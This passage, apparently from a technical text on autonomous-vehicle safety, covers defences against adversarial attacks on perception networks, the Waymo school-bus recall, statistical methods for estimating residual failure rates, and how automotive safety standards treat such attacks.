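The step also makes the classifier wrongly detect a pedestrian on an empty road with pixels (0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5), whose score rises from −0.40 to 0.07. Real training averages each step over many images, including empty roads, which limits this effect but doesn't always remove it. Training with ten steps of PGD also takes about eleven times the computation, because each update needs ten extra gradient calculations, but the finished network runs as fast as before.

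In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a small YOLO detector against patches on people and another against patches on stop signs, then measured the loss of accuracy on unaltered everyday photographs. When a box counted as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least 0.5, mAP fell from 56.2 to 53.9 for both versions. On a stricter measure that also requires closer overlaps, it fell from 37.1 to about 34.5. The second drop is proportionally larger, so the boxes probably became less precise too. The loss may be greater on street scenes, judging by the drop of about eight points in Halmosi and colleagues' segmentation tests.

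Protection against one attack often doesn't extend to others, because training corrects only the weaknesses found by the attack used during training. Wu and colleagues report that the adversarially trained detectors failed to generalise to unfamiliar threats. They were promoting a rival defence, but Halmosi and colleagues' results for segmentation also suggest this. A manufacturer that trains a network against printed patches on stop signs shouldn't assume that the network is protected against projected light or patches on lorries.

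### Cleaning the image and varying the network

An input check tries to remove the attack from the image before it reaches the network, without changing the network itself. Wu and colleagues compared several input checks with adversarial training and with their own defence, AdROD.

| Defence | mAP on ordinary images | Time per image, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | 1 |
| Adversarial training | 53.9 | 1 |
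| Smoothing sharp areas (LGS) | 47.2 | 1.1 |
| JPEG compression | 53.7 | 6.7 |
| Finding and removing patches (SAC) | 55.8 | 5.6 |
| Masking parts of the image in turn (ObjectSeeker) | 55.7 | 96.6 |
| AdROD, always on | 54.1 | 13.1 |

The fastest check reduces accuracy the most, and the most accurate checks are slow. On the small onboard computer that Wu and colleagues used, the unprotected detector processed about 67 images a second. At that speed, ObjectSeeker would need about 1.4 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 20 metres. How well the checks work also depends on what a patch looks like. For example, realistic patches with irregular outlines can defeat SAC, which its developers designed mainly for square patches with fine detail.

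AdROD instead randomises the detector to make it harder to target. For each frame, it uses random numbers to generate ten variants of the detector, each with slightly different weights and its own way of shuffling nearby pixels. Even an attacker who knows the whole design can't know the random numbers in advance. Without the defence, one attack on stop signs succeeded in 73% of frames. Varying only the weights reduced this to 61%, varying only the shuffling to 50%, and varying both to 20%.

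Running ten detectors cuts the processing rate to 5.4 images a second, so Wu and colleagues also built a version that runs extra detectors only when needed. A tracker follows each object, and if one vanishes abruptly for more than three frames, the software generates detector variants until one finds it again. In outdoor tests with printed patches, the attack still succeeded in about 6% of frames. This version can't recover an object that the ordinary detector has never detected, such as a pedestrian in dark clothing whom it misses throughout the approach. Neither version addresses phantom objects.

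### Detecting attacks

An attack detector raises an alarm but leaves the response to the car. Sahu and colleagues, who tested the two end-to-end driving models under blur, ghost objects and false colour, also built a detector. It compares the partly overlapping views from three cameras, and each frame with the previous one. Each check takes 0.16 milliseconds, and the detector classified all 4,450 test samples correctly.

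The detector got that perfect score only on the three attacks it was trained on, and the attackers didn't know it was there. Two general anomaly detectors in the same experiment caught all the blurred frames but none of the frames with ghost objects, and one classified every ordinary frame as an attack. So a detector may do badly on an attack it wasn't trained on.

False alarms are the other danger. The test produced none on 1,780 ordinary samples, all from one simulated route, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.17%. At 20 checks a second, that would mean up to about 120 false alarms an hour. The car also needs a safe response to an alarm, and stopping in a freeway lane because of a false one may be more dangerous than ignoring it. Sahu and colleagues suggest a backup controller that parks the car, but leave it for future work.

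### Other sensors and limits on driving

A second sensor protects the car best when it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose the camera and the LiDAR each miss 1% of pedestrians in clear weather and half in thick fog, and that their misses are independent within each condition. If 1% of encounters happen in fog, each sensor misses about 1.5% of pedestrians overall. Multiplying the two overall rates gives a 0.02% chance that both miss the same pedestrian, but the actual chance is 0.26%, about twelve times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the fog.

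The car also needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it will brake for false detections from both. Requiring the two to agree would make it miss any obstacle that one of them fails to detect. LiDAR is little help with information carried by colour or light, such as a flashing signal. A network that combines data from both sensors may also depend too heavily on one of them, as the blurred-camera tests suggested.

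The simplest safeguard is to keep the car away from the conditions in which it fails. After its robotaxis entered closed construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes. According to NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, the company began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. A separate notice from NHTSA (2026) describes tighter weather limits and new map data as an interim remedy for cars that could drive into floodwater. Limits like these work at once and need no retraining, but someone has to recognise the dangerous condition before the car reaches it. The company also lifts them when it declares the repair finished, so whether they are lifted too early depends on the retest.

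### Testing the repair

Engineers overestimate the gain from a repair when they test it on the same failures they used to make it. Suppose they have 100 confirmed failures on backlit pedestrians, each from a different drive. They retrain the network on 80 and hold out the other 20. The repaired network detects 76 of the 80 (95%) but only 9 of the 20 (45%). Testing on all 100 would give a detection rate of 85%.

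Even 45% overstates the effect of the new images. The engineers collected these test images because the old network failed on them, and some of the failures were so narrow that almost any retraining would have corrected them. To find out how many, they can train the network again on the old data with a different random start. If that version detects 4 of the 20, the new images account for only about 5 of the 9 successes.

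The engineers should reserve some failures from every group for testing, again splitting the data by whole drives, and limit how often they use them. Suppose a repair passes if the network detects at least 8 of the 20 reserved failures. If retraining was useless and the network has a 20% chance of detecting each one, it would pass only 3% of the time, but the chance of at least one pass in ten such attempts is 28%. A second reserved set, used only to test the final version, avoids this problem.

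As after any update, the tester has to generate new attack images for the repaired network and include any added filter or detector in the optimisation. Leaving one kind of attack, such as projected light, out of training and then testing on it shows whether the protection extends to new kinds of attack.

Testing should also cover ordinary driving cases, since a small loss of accuracy there can cancel the gain. Suppose the repair reduces the miss rate for backlit pedestrians from 10% to 6%. Among 100,000 pedestrians, of whom 2,000 are backlit, it prevents 80 misses. If it also raises the miss rate for the other 98,000 from 1% to 1.1%, it adds 98 misses.

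Finding a change that small by labelling random frames would take a huge number of labels. Fewer labels are needed if the old and new networks are run on the same unlabelled frames and only those on which they disagree about whether a pedestrian is present are labelled. Where they agree, the repair has changed nothing. If they disagree on 700 of 98,000 frames, and labelling those 700 shows that the old network is right on 400 and the new one on 300, the repair has added a net 100 errors. If the frames are independent, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 50.

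The tester should then repeat the closed-loop tests with the complete driving software, because a change in one part can turn a harmless rule in another part into a fault.

### The Waymo school-bus recall

That kind of interaction is the official explanation for why Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses in autumn 2025. No attacker was involved. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off. The agency opened an investigation in October.

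In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the fault to driving behaviour rather than perception. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, a car yielding to a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the behaviour.

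An earlier recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, is less clear. It attributes Waymo's collisions with gates and chains either to how the cars detected them or to how they responded. The school-bus explanation may not cover every incident either. According to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, Waymo has said that the Atlanta car couldn't see the flashing lights or the stop sign. That would be a blocked view rather than a network misreading a visible signal.

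Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. After the fix, the software no longer put keeping out of a bus's way ahead of the duty to stay still. The recall report mentions "successful validation" but doesn't describe the tests.

Reports of violations continued. The Austin school district complained of five in a memo dated 20 November. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports only that they occurred after 5 November, when the update was still reaching cars, so some or all may have involved the old software. School Transportation News also reports that by mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations since the start of the school year, including one on 12 January, well after the update.

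That January incident had a different immediate cause. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The question suggests that the software hadn't established whether the signals were on, so uncertain perception may have contributed, but the NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

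A car could have passed a retest that replayed the autumn failures and still had this weakness. That retest would have checked that the car stays still when it calculates that it is blocking the bus. A test of the whole behaviour would start with a stopped bus and vary the conditions around it, including hidden lights, wrong answers from remote workers and other drivers who pass illegally, as five did in January.

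On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a completed recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the update. The agency will also examine what caused those later incidents. It hasn't concluded that the fix failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but Bot Mutiny could not check that claim for its article *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

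The later incidents show that the update didn't end the violations, but it may still have made them rarer. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and the period since then is much longer. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next ten, most would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 3. NHTSA keeps the total confidential. A proper comparison also needs the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus, which NHTSA requested from Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025).

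The Austin district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to stop operating when it knows its cars are breaking traffic law. Half a year later, Waymo did restrict freeway driving while it investigated the construction-zone failures. The same precaution in Austin would have suspended service for about eight hours each school day and kept children from being exposed to a repair that hadn't yet been shown to work on the road.

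## Estimating the remaining risk from selected tests

Even a successful repair leaves some failures. Before putting its cars back in service, a manufacturer needs to know how often the remaining failures will occur. It has thousands of labelled tests, but testers picked most of them because the network seemed likely to fail on them. The share of failures among these tests is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate on the road. Testers can correct for this if they know how likely each input was to enter the sample.

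### Weighting the results

Suppose a ranking method gives high scores to 1,000 images in a pool and low scores to the other 9,000. Testers label 200 random images from each group and find 60 failures among the high-scoring images and one among the low-scoring ones. The raw failure rate is 61 out of 400, or 15.25%. But the high-scoring images make up half of the labels and only a tenth of the pool. Weighting each group by its share of the pool gives

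0.1 × 60/200 + 0.9 × 1/200 = 3.45%.

The pool therefore holds about 345 failures, whereas the raw rate would give 1,525. Each labelled high-scoring image represents five images in the pool, and each low-scoring one 45.

The estimate depends heavily on the single failure in the low-scoring group. Without it the estimate would be 3.0%, and with a second one it would be 3.9%, whereas one more high-scoring failure would add only 0.05 percentage points. The variance of the estimate is the sum of W²p(1 − p)/n over the groups, where W is a group's share of the pool, p its failure rate and n its number of labels. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is about 0.55 percentage points here. The low-scoring group supplies 13% of the estimate and two-thirds of the variance. One failure in 200 is compatible with anything from one to nearly 250 failures among the 9,000 low-scoring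 images, so the true rate could be well above 3.45%.

This is still better than ignoring the scores. A random sample of 400 images from the whole pool would contain about 14 failures and give a standard error of 0.9 points. Matching the precision of the two groups would take nearly 1,100 random labels.

The same weighting works when each image has its own chance of selection. If image i had probability πᵢ of entering the sample, and zᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate for a pool of N images is

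(1/N) × Σ zᵢ/πᵢ,

summed over the labelled images. Every image in the pool needs some chance of selection. If testers label only the top of the list, no formula can recover the failures at the bottom, including the confident errors that rankings tend to miss.

A tester can also label all the highest-ranked frames and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the top 700 frames in a pool of 100,000 contain 420 failures, and 300 random frames from the remaining 99,300 contain two. Each sampled frame represents 331 frames, so the estimate is 420 + 2 × 331 = 1,082 failures, or 1.1% of the pool. This estimate is very rough because 662 of those failures are extrapolated from two frames.

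Some selection methods try to use the same labels both to find failures and to estimate accuracy. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) introduced DeepEST, one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues compared. DeepEST adapts its choices as labels come in and never picks the same input twice. *DeepSample* (2024) defines the combined goal as an unbiased accuracy estimate with the smallest possible variance, from a sample that exposes as many failures as possible.

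Weighting gives the failure rate for the pool, which may differ from the rate on the road. If a network fails on 6% of night-time frames and 1% of daytime frames, its failure rate is 3.5% in a pool where half the frames come from night drives. For a robotaxi that does a tenth of its driving at night, the rate would be 1.5%. To convert the pool rate into the road rate, the manufacturer needs the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs where the car will drive.

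### Looking for faults or imitating ordinary use

Software engineers argued about selected tests long before they tested neural networks. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for inputs likely to cause failures, from operational testing, which draws inputs at random from the operational profile. Most companies relied on debug testing. Supporters of the Cleanroom development method generally left it out, arguing that operational testing finds the failures that users will meet most often. One critic, Boris Beizer, replied that this approach led to false confidence.

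Frankl and colleagues compared the two by how reliable a program is after testers have fixed everything they found. They avoid the word "fault", because programmers can fix the same failure in different ways, and speak of a failure region, a set of failing inputs that one change removes. Let qᵢ be the chance that an input in ordinary use falls in region i, and dᵢ the chance that one test does. After T tests, the expected failure probability is

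Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ.

In operational testing dᵢ equals qᵢ. A debug tester can make dᵢ much larger for some regions, but has to guess which ones.

For example, a network might have one fault that affects backlit pedestrians and occurs in one of every 1,000 inputs, and another that affects an unusual projected pattern and occurs in one of every million. After 1,000 operational tests, the expected failure probability is about 370 per million. A team that runs the same number of tests but searches mainly for projected patterns might hit the rare fault in 10% of them and the common one in only 0.01%. It would almost certainly remove the rare fault, but the expected failure probability would still be about 905 per million. If a team instead concentrated on glare and hit the common fault in 2% of its tests, it would almost certainly remove that fault, and the expected failure probability would fall to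 about one per million.

Removing the faults that targeted tests find improves reliability more when the tests trigger common faults more often than ordinary driving does. Reliability improves little if the tests keep finding faults that almost never matter on the road. Frankl and colleagues call the extreme case the "debugger's nightmare", in which testing repeatedly seems to succeed without making the program noticeably more reliable.

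A tester who is good at finding failures can still be less likely to meet a reliability target than one who draws tests at random from ordinary use. In one example, a program has one region with a failure rate of 1% and five with 0.1% each, and the target is a total failure rate of 1% or less. The debug tester aims one test at each region and has a 50% chance of hitting each of the five small ones, 500 times the rate in ordinary use. This tester finds at least one failure 97% of the time but meets the target only 4.1% of the time. Six operational tests, drawn from ordinary use, find a failure only 8.7% of the time but meet the target 5.8% of the time, because all six can hit the 1% region.

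The better method can also change as testing goes on. In another of their examples, debug testing is good at finding the one large failure region but poor at finding the 19 smaller ones. Debug testing leaves the more reliable program after 400 tests, but operational testing catches up at about 1,300. After 10,000 tests, the expected failure probability is 0.07% with operational testing and 0.19% with debug testing.

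The cost of a test matters too. When failures are rare, debug testing is better in the single-region case if d times the number of debug tests exceeds q times the number of operational tests that the same money would buy. For example, a simulated scene that costs 50 times as much as a recorded frame has to be more than 50 times as likely to reveal the fault to be the better choice.

These calculations assume that testers notice every failure and that every fix works without causing new failures. The school-bus recall shows that this is optimistic. The calculations also measure importance only by frequency, so a manufacturer would need to repeat them for each level of harm.

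Once the common faults are gone, operational testing rarely finds any others, and targeted testing is the only realistic way to improve the system further. But as Frankl and colleagues point out, targeted testing can't demonstrate how reliable the system has become. They also cite preliminary results suggesting that a debug tester who does better on average may still leave more programs with unacceptably high failure rates. A car maker has one program to release, so a good average across many programs gives limited assurance about that one. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Strigini and Pizza, 1998) examines how results vary with the quality of the program.

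### The rule of three

A run of random tests without a failure puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, the limit is 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 successes in a row would have less than a 5% chance.

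The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. It also rises with the confidence required, and is 4.6/n for 99% confidence with no failures.

The rule applies only to random tests. If a network passes the 300 highest-ranked tests in a pool, the 1% limit holds for the whole pool only if the ranking put the inputs most likely to fail at the top, and a few confident errors can break that assumption. The rule does apply to the low-scoring group in the earlier example, because the 200 labeled images were chosen from it at random. If none of them had been failures, testers could have said with 95% confidence that no more than 1.5% of the group, or about 135 images, were failures.

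### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to road tests. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

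Estimating the death rate takes much longer than setting an upper limit on it. An estimate to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars about 400 years. Setting an upper limit on the injury rate is easier because injuries are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four million injury-free miles would be enough.

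Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the safety of self-driving cars before their release, at least for deaths and injuries. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in their first calculation. But Waymo drove most of those miles after opening its service to the public, so they don't refute the argument about testing before release.

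The total mileage doesn't settle the question of deaths either. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just pass the test. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes and doesn't report them separately. It points to simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations are Waymo's own, and the results depend on how well they reproduce the crashes.

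With so few deaths, which ones are counted can change the estimate. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's published comparison doesn't include Dallas, but counting one such death in 271 million miles would raise the 95% limit from 1.1 to 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles.

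### What the fleet data show

There is now enough driving to draw conclusions about less severe outcomes. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which its car made contact, regardless of fault, except when the car was parked in a valid space.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
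|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The published figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance. Three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of up to nine over that distance, which would still be 85% below the human figure. The difference is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

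The gap varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93. They had 88 rear-end crashes, about half the expected 169.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, also found a large reduction. Its study *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

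IIHS did its own analysis but relied on the companies' crash reports and on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Its researchers also had to judge which of 736 crashes a person would have reported, and kept 22%. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. Critics can point out that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The second point is persuasive because crashes with an airbag deployment fell by as much as crashes with an injury.

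The comparison also has more specific limits that matter more to a tester. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones, and covers cities with hardly any snow. A low overall crash rate can also hide a specific fault. Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses in the same months that the fleet had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Although the data are strong evidence that the cars have been safer than the average human driver on these streets, they provide little evidence about how the cars handle any one rare condition or deliberate attacks.

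### Making rare events common

Accelerated testing shortens the wait for rare events by making them more frequent in simulation, then correcting for the change. The usual method is importance sampling. If p(x) is the probability of situation x on the road and g(x) its probability in the tests, each failure gets the weight p(x)/g(x). The estimated failure rate after n tests is

(1/n) × Σ zᵢ × p(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ).

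Suppose one lane change in 10,000 is a dangerous cut-in, where a driver moves sharply into the gap ahead of the self-driving car. A simulator makes half of its 1,000 lane changes dangerous, and the car crashes in ten of those 500. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 1/5,000, so the estimate is two crashes per million lane changes. Without the extra cut-ins, the simulator would need about five million lane changes to produce ten crashes.

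Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2017) tested this approach in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios Based on Importance Sampling Techniques*. They used driving data collected in Michigan to model how people change lanes, then shifted the model towards risky cut-ins, using a search to find the most efficient shift. Their simulations estimated conflict, crash and injury rates for a modelled automated car about 2,000 to 20,000 times as fast as ordinary driving would.

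At those speeds, 275 million miles would shrink to between about 14,000 and 140,000. But the estimate would cover only crashes caused by cut-ins, for a simplified car in a simulator. Perception failures are harder to estimate this way, since testers would need the probability of every relevant combination of glare, clothing, posture and background. Nobody has measured most of these probabilities, and errors in them would carry into the estimate. In the cut-in case, if the assumed frequency of dangerous cut-ins is half the true one, the estimated crash rate is also half what it should be.

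Unexpected failures can also distort the estimate. In the example above, each ordinary lane change has a weight of about two, so a single crash in one would raise the estimate from two crashes per million to about 2,000. If the simulator never generates motorcycles that ride between lanes, the estimate leaves out crashes with them, and nothing in the results shows the omission. Testers can reduce both problems by running a good share of ordinary situations alongside the risky ones.

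### Repeated frames and new software

The rule of three applies to independent tests, and neighbouring video frames aren't independent. The 100 clips described earlier contained 24,000 frames but were equivalent to only about 111 independent ones. If the network made no errors on them, dividing 3 by 24,000 would give an upper limit of 0.0125% on its error rate. The correct limit is 3 divided by 111, or about 2.7%, which is more than 200 times as high.

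One solution is to count a whole sequence of inputs, from a standard starting state, as a single test, as Frankl and colleagues suggest for programs that run continuously. For a car, the sequence could be one complete drive, and the result would be a failure rate per drive. Drives can still resemble each other if they share a foggy evening or a badly marked junction, so testers should spread them over different days and places.

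Failures can also cluster across a fleet because the cars share software. One confusing ramp closure, like those behind the June 2026 recall, can mislead every car that passes it in a night. If 40 failures come from only four closures, the estimated rate has a standard error of about 50%, compared with 16% for 40 independent failures. Error bars on crash statistics are usually calculated assuming independence, so they may be too narrow for this kind of fault.

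After a software update, data from earlier releases may not describe the current car. If a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, split equally among ten successive releases, the latest release has driven only 27.5 million. Using only those miles, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is 11 per 100 million miles, compared with 1.1 using all the miles.

Waymo pools nearly all its driverless miles across releases. It argues that splitting them would reduce statistical power and that studies of older safety technology also group different versions. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the service's effect on road safety so far. The pooled miles are much weaker evidence about the next release, because a release can introduce a fault that none of the earlier miles could have revealed, as happened with the school buses.

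A manufacturer can reuse some of the old evidence by comparing the old and new releases. If both networks give the same output on 3,000 independent random frames, the rule of three limits the share of frames on which they differ to 0.1%. The new network's failure rate can then be at most 0.1 percentage points higher than the old one's. This bound is useful for a network that fails on 1% of frames, but far too loose to rule out a new fault that appears in one frame in a million.

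### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

All these estimates depend on how often each situation occurs. Fog is no more common because a network handles it badly, but an attacker looks for situations the network handles badly and creates them. Frankl and colleagues write the failure probability as the sum of Q(t) over the failing inputs t, where Q is the operational profile. An attacker who finds one failing input and can reproduce it reliably can raise that input's share of the profile at the site of the attack from almost zero to nearly 100%.

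A pattern of shadows that makes the network miss a stop sign might occur by chance on one approach in ten million. At a junction with 1,000 approaches a day, that would happen about once every 27 years. Somebody who paints the same pattern on the sign could cause a failure on almost every approach, even though the network hasn't changed and the original estimate was correct for ordinary driving.

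Police and insurers estimate the rates of some deliberate acts, such as burglary, and a robotaxi company could count how often people trap its cars with traffic cones. Such rates are useful for planning while behaviour stays roughly the same, but they can jump when someone publishes an easier method, and defences also change them. There is no past rate for adversarial patterns on public roads, and the absence of documented attacks over hundreds of millions of miles doesn't show what would happen if somebody tried one.

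A perception system that withstands every attack in a laboratory may still be vulnerable. If testers try 1,000 random patterns and none works, the rule of three puts the success rate of such patterns below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 0.3%, an attacker who tried another 1,000 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that worked. A competent attacker would probably need fewer attempts, because they could use each result to improve the next pattern.

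### Measuring the attacker's effort

Testers can choose a threat model and measure how many queries, how much computing time and how many days of expert work it takes to find the first failure. Suppose they run a black-box attack 20 times from random starting points, and no run succeeds within 5,000 queries. They can say with 95% confidence that this attack would succeed within 5,000 queries in no more than about 14% of runs. This bound is valid because the testers know exactly how each run chooses its starting point. It covers only that attack, and a better one might need only 50 queries.

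Finding a pattern can also take much more effort than using it. Morgulis and colleagues generated about 1,500 altered signs before they had a small set worth printing, but anyone with the finished files could print another copy. If one design works on a whole fleet, a single search is enough to attack thousands of cars. Testers should therefore report both the effort needed for the first success and the effort needed to repeat it on another sign or car.

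They can also estimate the chance of harm once an attack is in place. The risk from a particular attack is

P(attack) × P(harm | attack).

Nobody can reliably estimate the first factor, but tests can put an upper bound on the second. If a car approaches an altered stop sign 60 times on a track, at speeds and in lighting sampled at random from those at a real junction, and stops every time, the chance that it would run that sign is at most about 5%. This bound is weak for a sign that stays up all day, because at 5% per approach, 100 approaches would lead to about five violations. The manufacturer therefore also needs to know how quickly its staff would notice the first violation and reroute the other cars.

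## Using the test results in a safety case

To show that a car is safe enough to release, a manufacturer has to combine estimates of the failure rate and of the effort an attack would take with everything else it knows about the car. It does this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the drafters of the UN's new rules on automated driving chose safety cases rather than a single performance figure for every car to reach.

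### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into narrower claims, until a test report or a calculation can support each one. The argument is the reasoning that links this evidence to the claims. Assumptions are conditions accepted without proof in that reasoning.

For example, a manufacturer might claim that its network misses no more than 1% of pedestrians in daylight. The evidence is a test in which the network detected all 300 pedestrians. The argument is that testers picked the pedestrians at random, so the 1% limit holds with 95% confidence. The assumption is that the test recordings come from streets like those where the car will drive. If the manufacturer expands to another city, the test report is still accurate but may no longer support the claim.

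The table sets out a short safety case for a pedestrian detector. Its overall claim is that the detector is safe enough for a car that drives in one city, in daylight, at up to 50 km/h.

| Claim | Evidence | Where the argument could break |
|---|---|---|
| The car can stop for a pedestrian 30 metres ahead if the detector responds within two-thirds of a second | Stopping calculation, closed-loop and track tests | The road is wet, or the simulator ignored the software's delay |
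| The test data resemble the streets where the car will drive | Operational profile, checks for invalid images | A new district has many more wheelchair users |
| The detector responds in time often enough | Random sample of drives | Testers counted neighbouring frames as independent |
| Engineers searched for weaknesses and repaired them | Ranked tests, retests on reserved failures | The ranking put confident misses at the bottom |
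| Attacks within the threat model don't delay detection for longer | New attacks on this network, track tests, proofs for small changes | An attacker uses a method nobody tried |
| The company will notice if the detector gets worse | Incident reports, disagreements between sensors | The camera and the LiDAR miss the same person |

Good test results can't compensate for a wrong assumption. The stopping calculation assumes braking at 7 m/s². On a wet road the car might manage only 4 m/s² and need 31 metres to stop. It would then hit a pedestrian 30 metres ahead at about 10 km/h, even if the detector responded at once.

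The safety case also needs a number for "often enough". Suppose the manufacturer accepts one collision of this kind per 100 million kilometres, and a pedestrian steps out at this distance once every 10,000 kilometres. That allows one collision in 10,000 encounters. If LiDAR compensates for nine out of ten of the detector's late responses, the detector may respond late in one encounter in 1,000. Supporting the one-in-1,000 figure takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a late response. The nine-in-ten figure for LiDAR needs separate evidence, from fog and darkness as well as clear weather.

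### What the standards cover

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a broken camera. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, a working camera and a network running as designed can still miss a backlit pedestrian.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the ISO 21448 process. Engineers analyse what could cause harm and which conditions could trigger it. They test the dangerous scenarios they know about, then look for unknown ones and estimate how likely the car is to meet those that remain. If the risk is too high, they change the system and repeat the process. Test prioritisation is most useful in the search for unknown scenarios.

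ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI, mainly machine learning, in production vehicles. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors. It describes properties of AI systems that can support a claim that no unreasonable risk remains, but doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO already lists it for revision.

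ISO/SAE 21434, from 2021, covers the cybersecurity of a vehicle's electronic systems. Engineers using it work out how an attacker could cause harm, then rate each route by its feasibility and the severity of the result. UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, covers safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists the subjects a safety case has to address, but the manufacturer chooses the design, the tests and the pass marks.

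A sticker that hides a stop sign can go unaddressed under these standards. Borg and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse but explicitly excludes attacks, so a safety team may pass the sticker to the security team. The security team may focus on wireless connections, software updates and encryption keys, and regard the sticker as a perception problem because nobody has broken into the car. ISO/PAS 8800 could cover the sticker, since a missed sign is an inadequate output whatever caused it, but its published scope doesn't mention attackers. BSI's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* shows that ISO 34502, a standard for testing driving scenarios on motorways, excludes cybersecurity from its scope.

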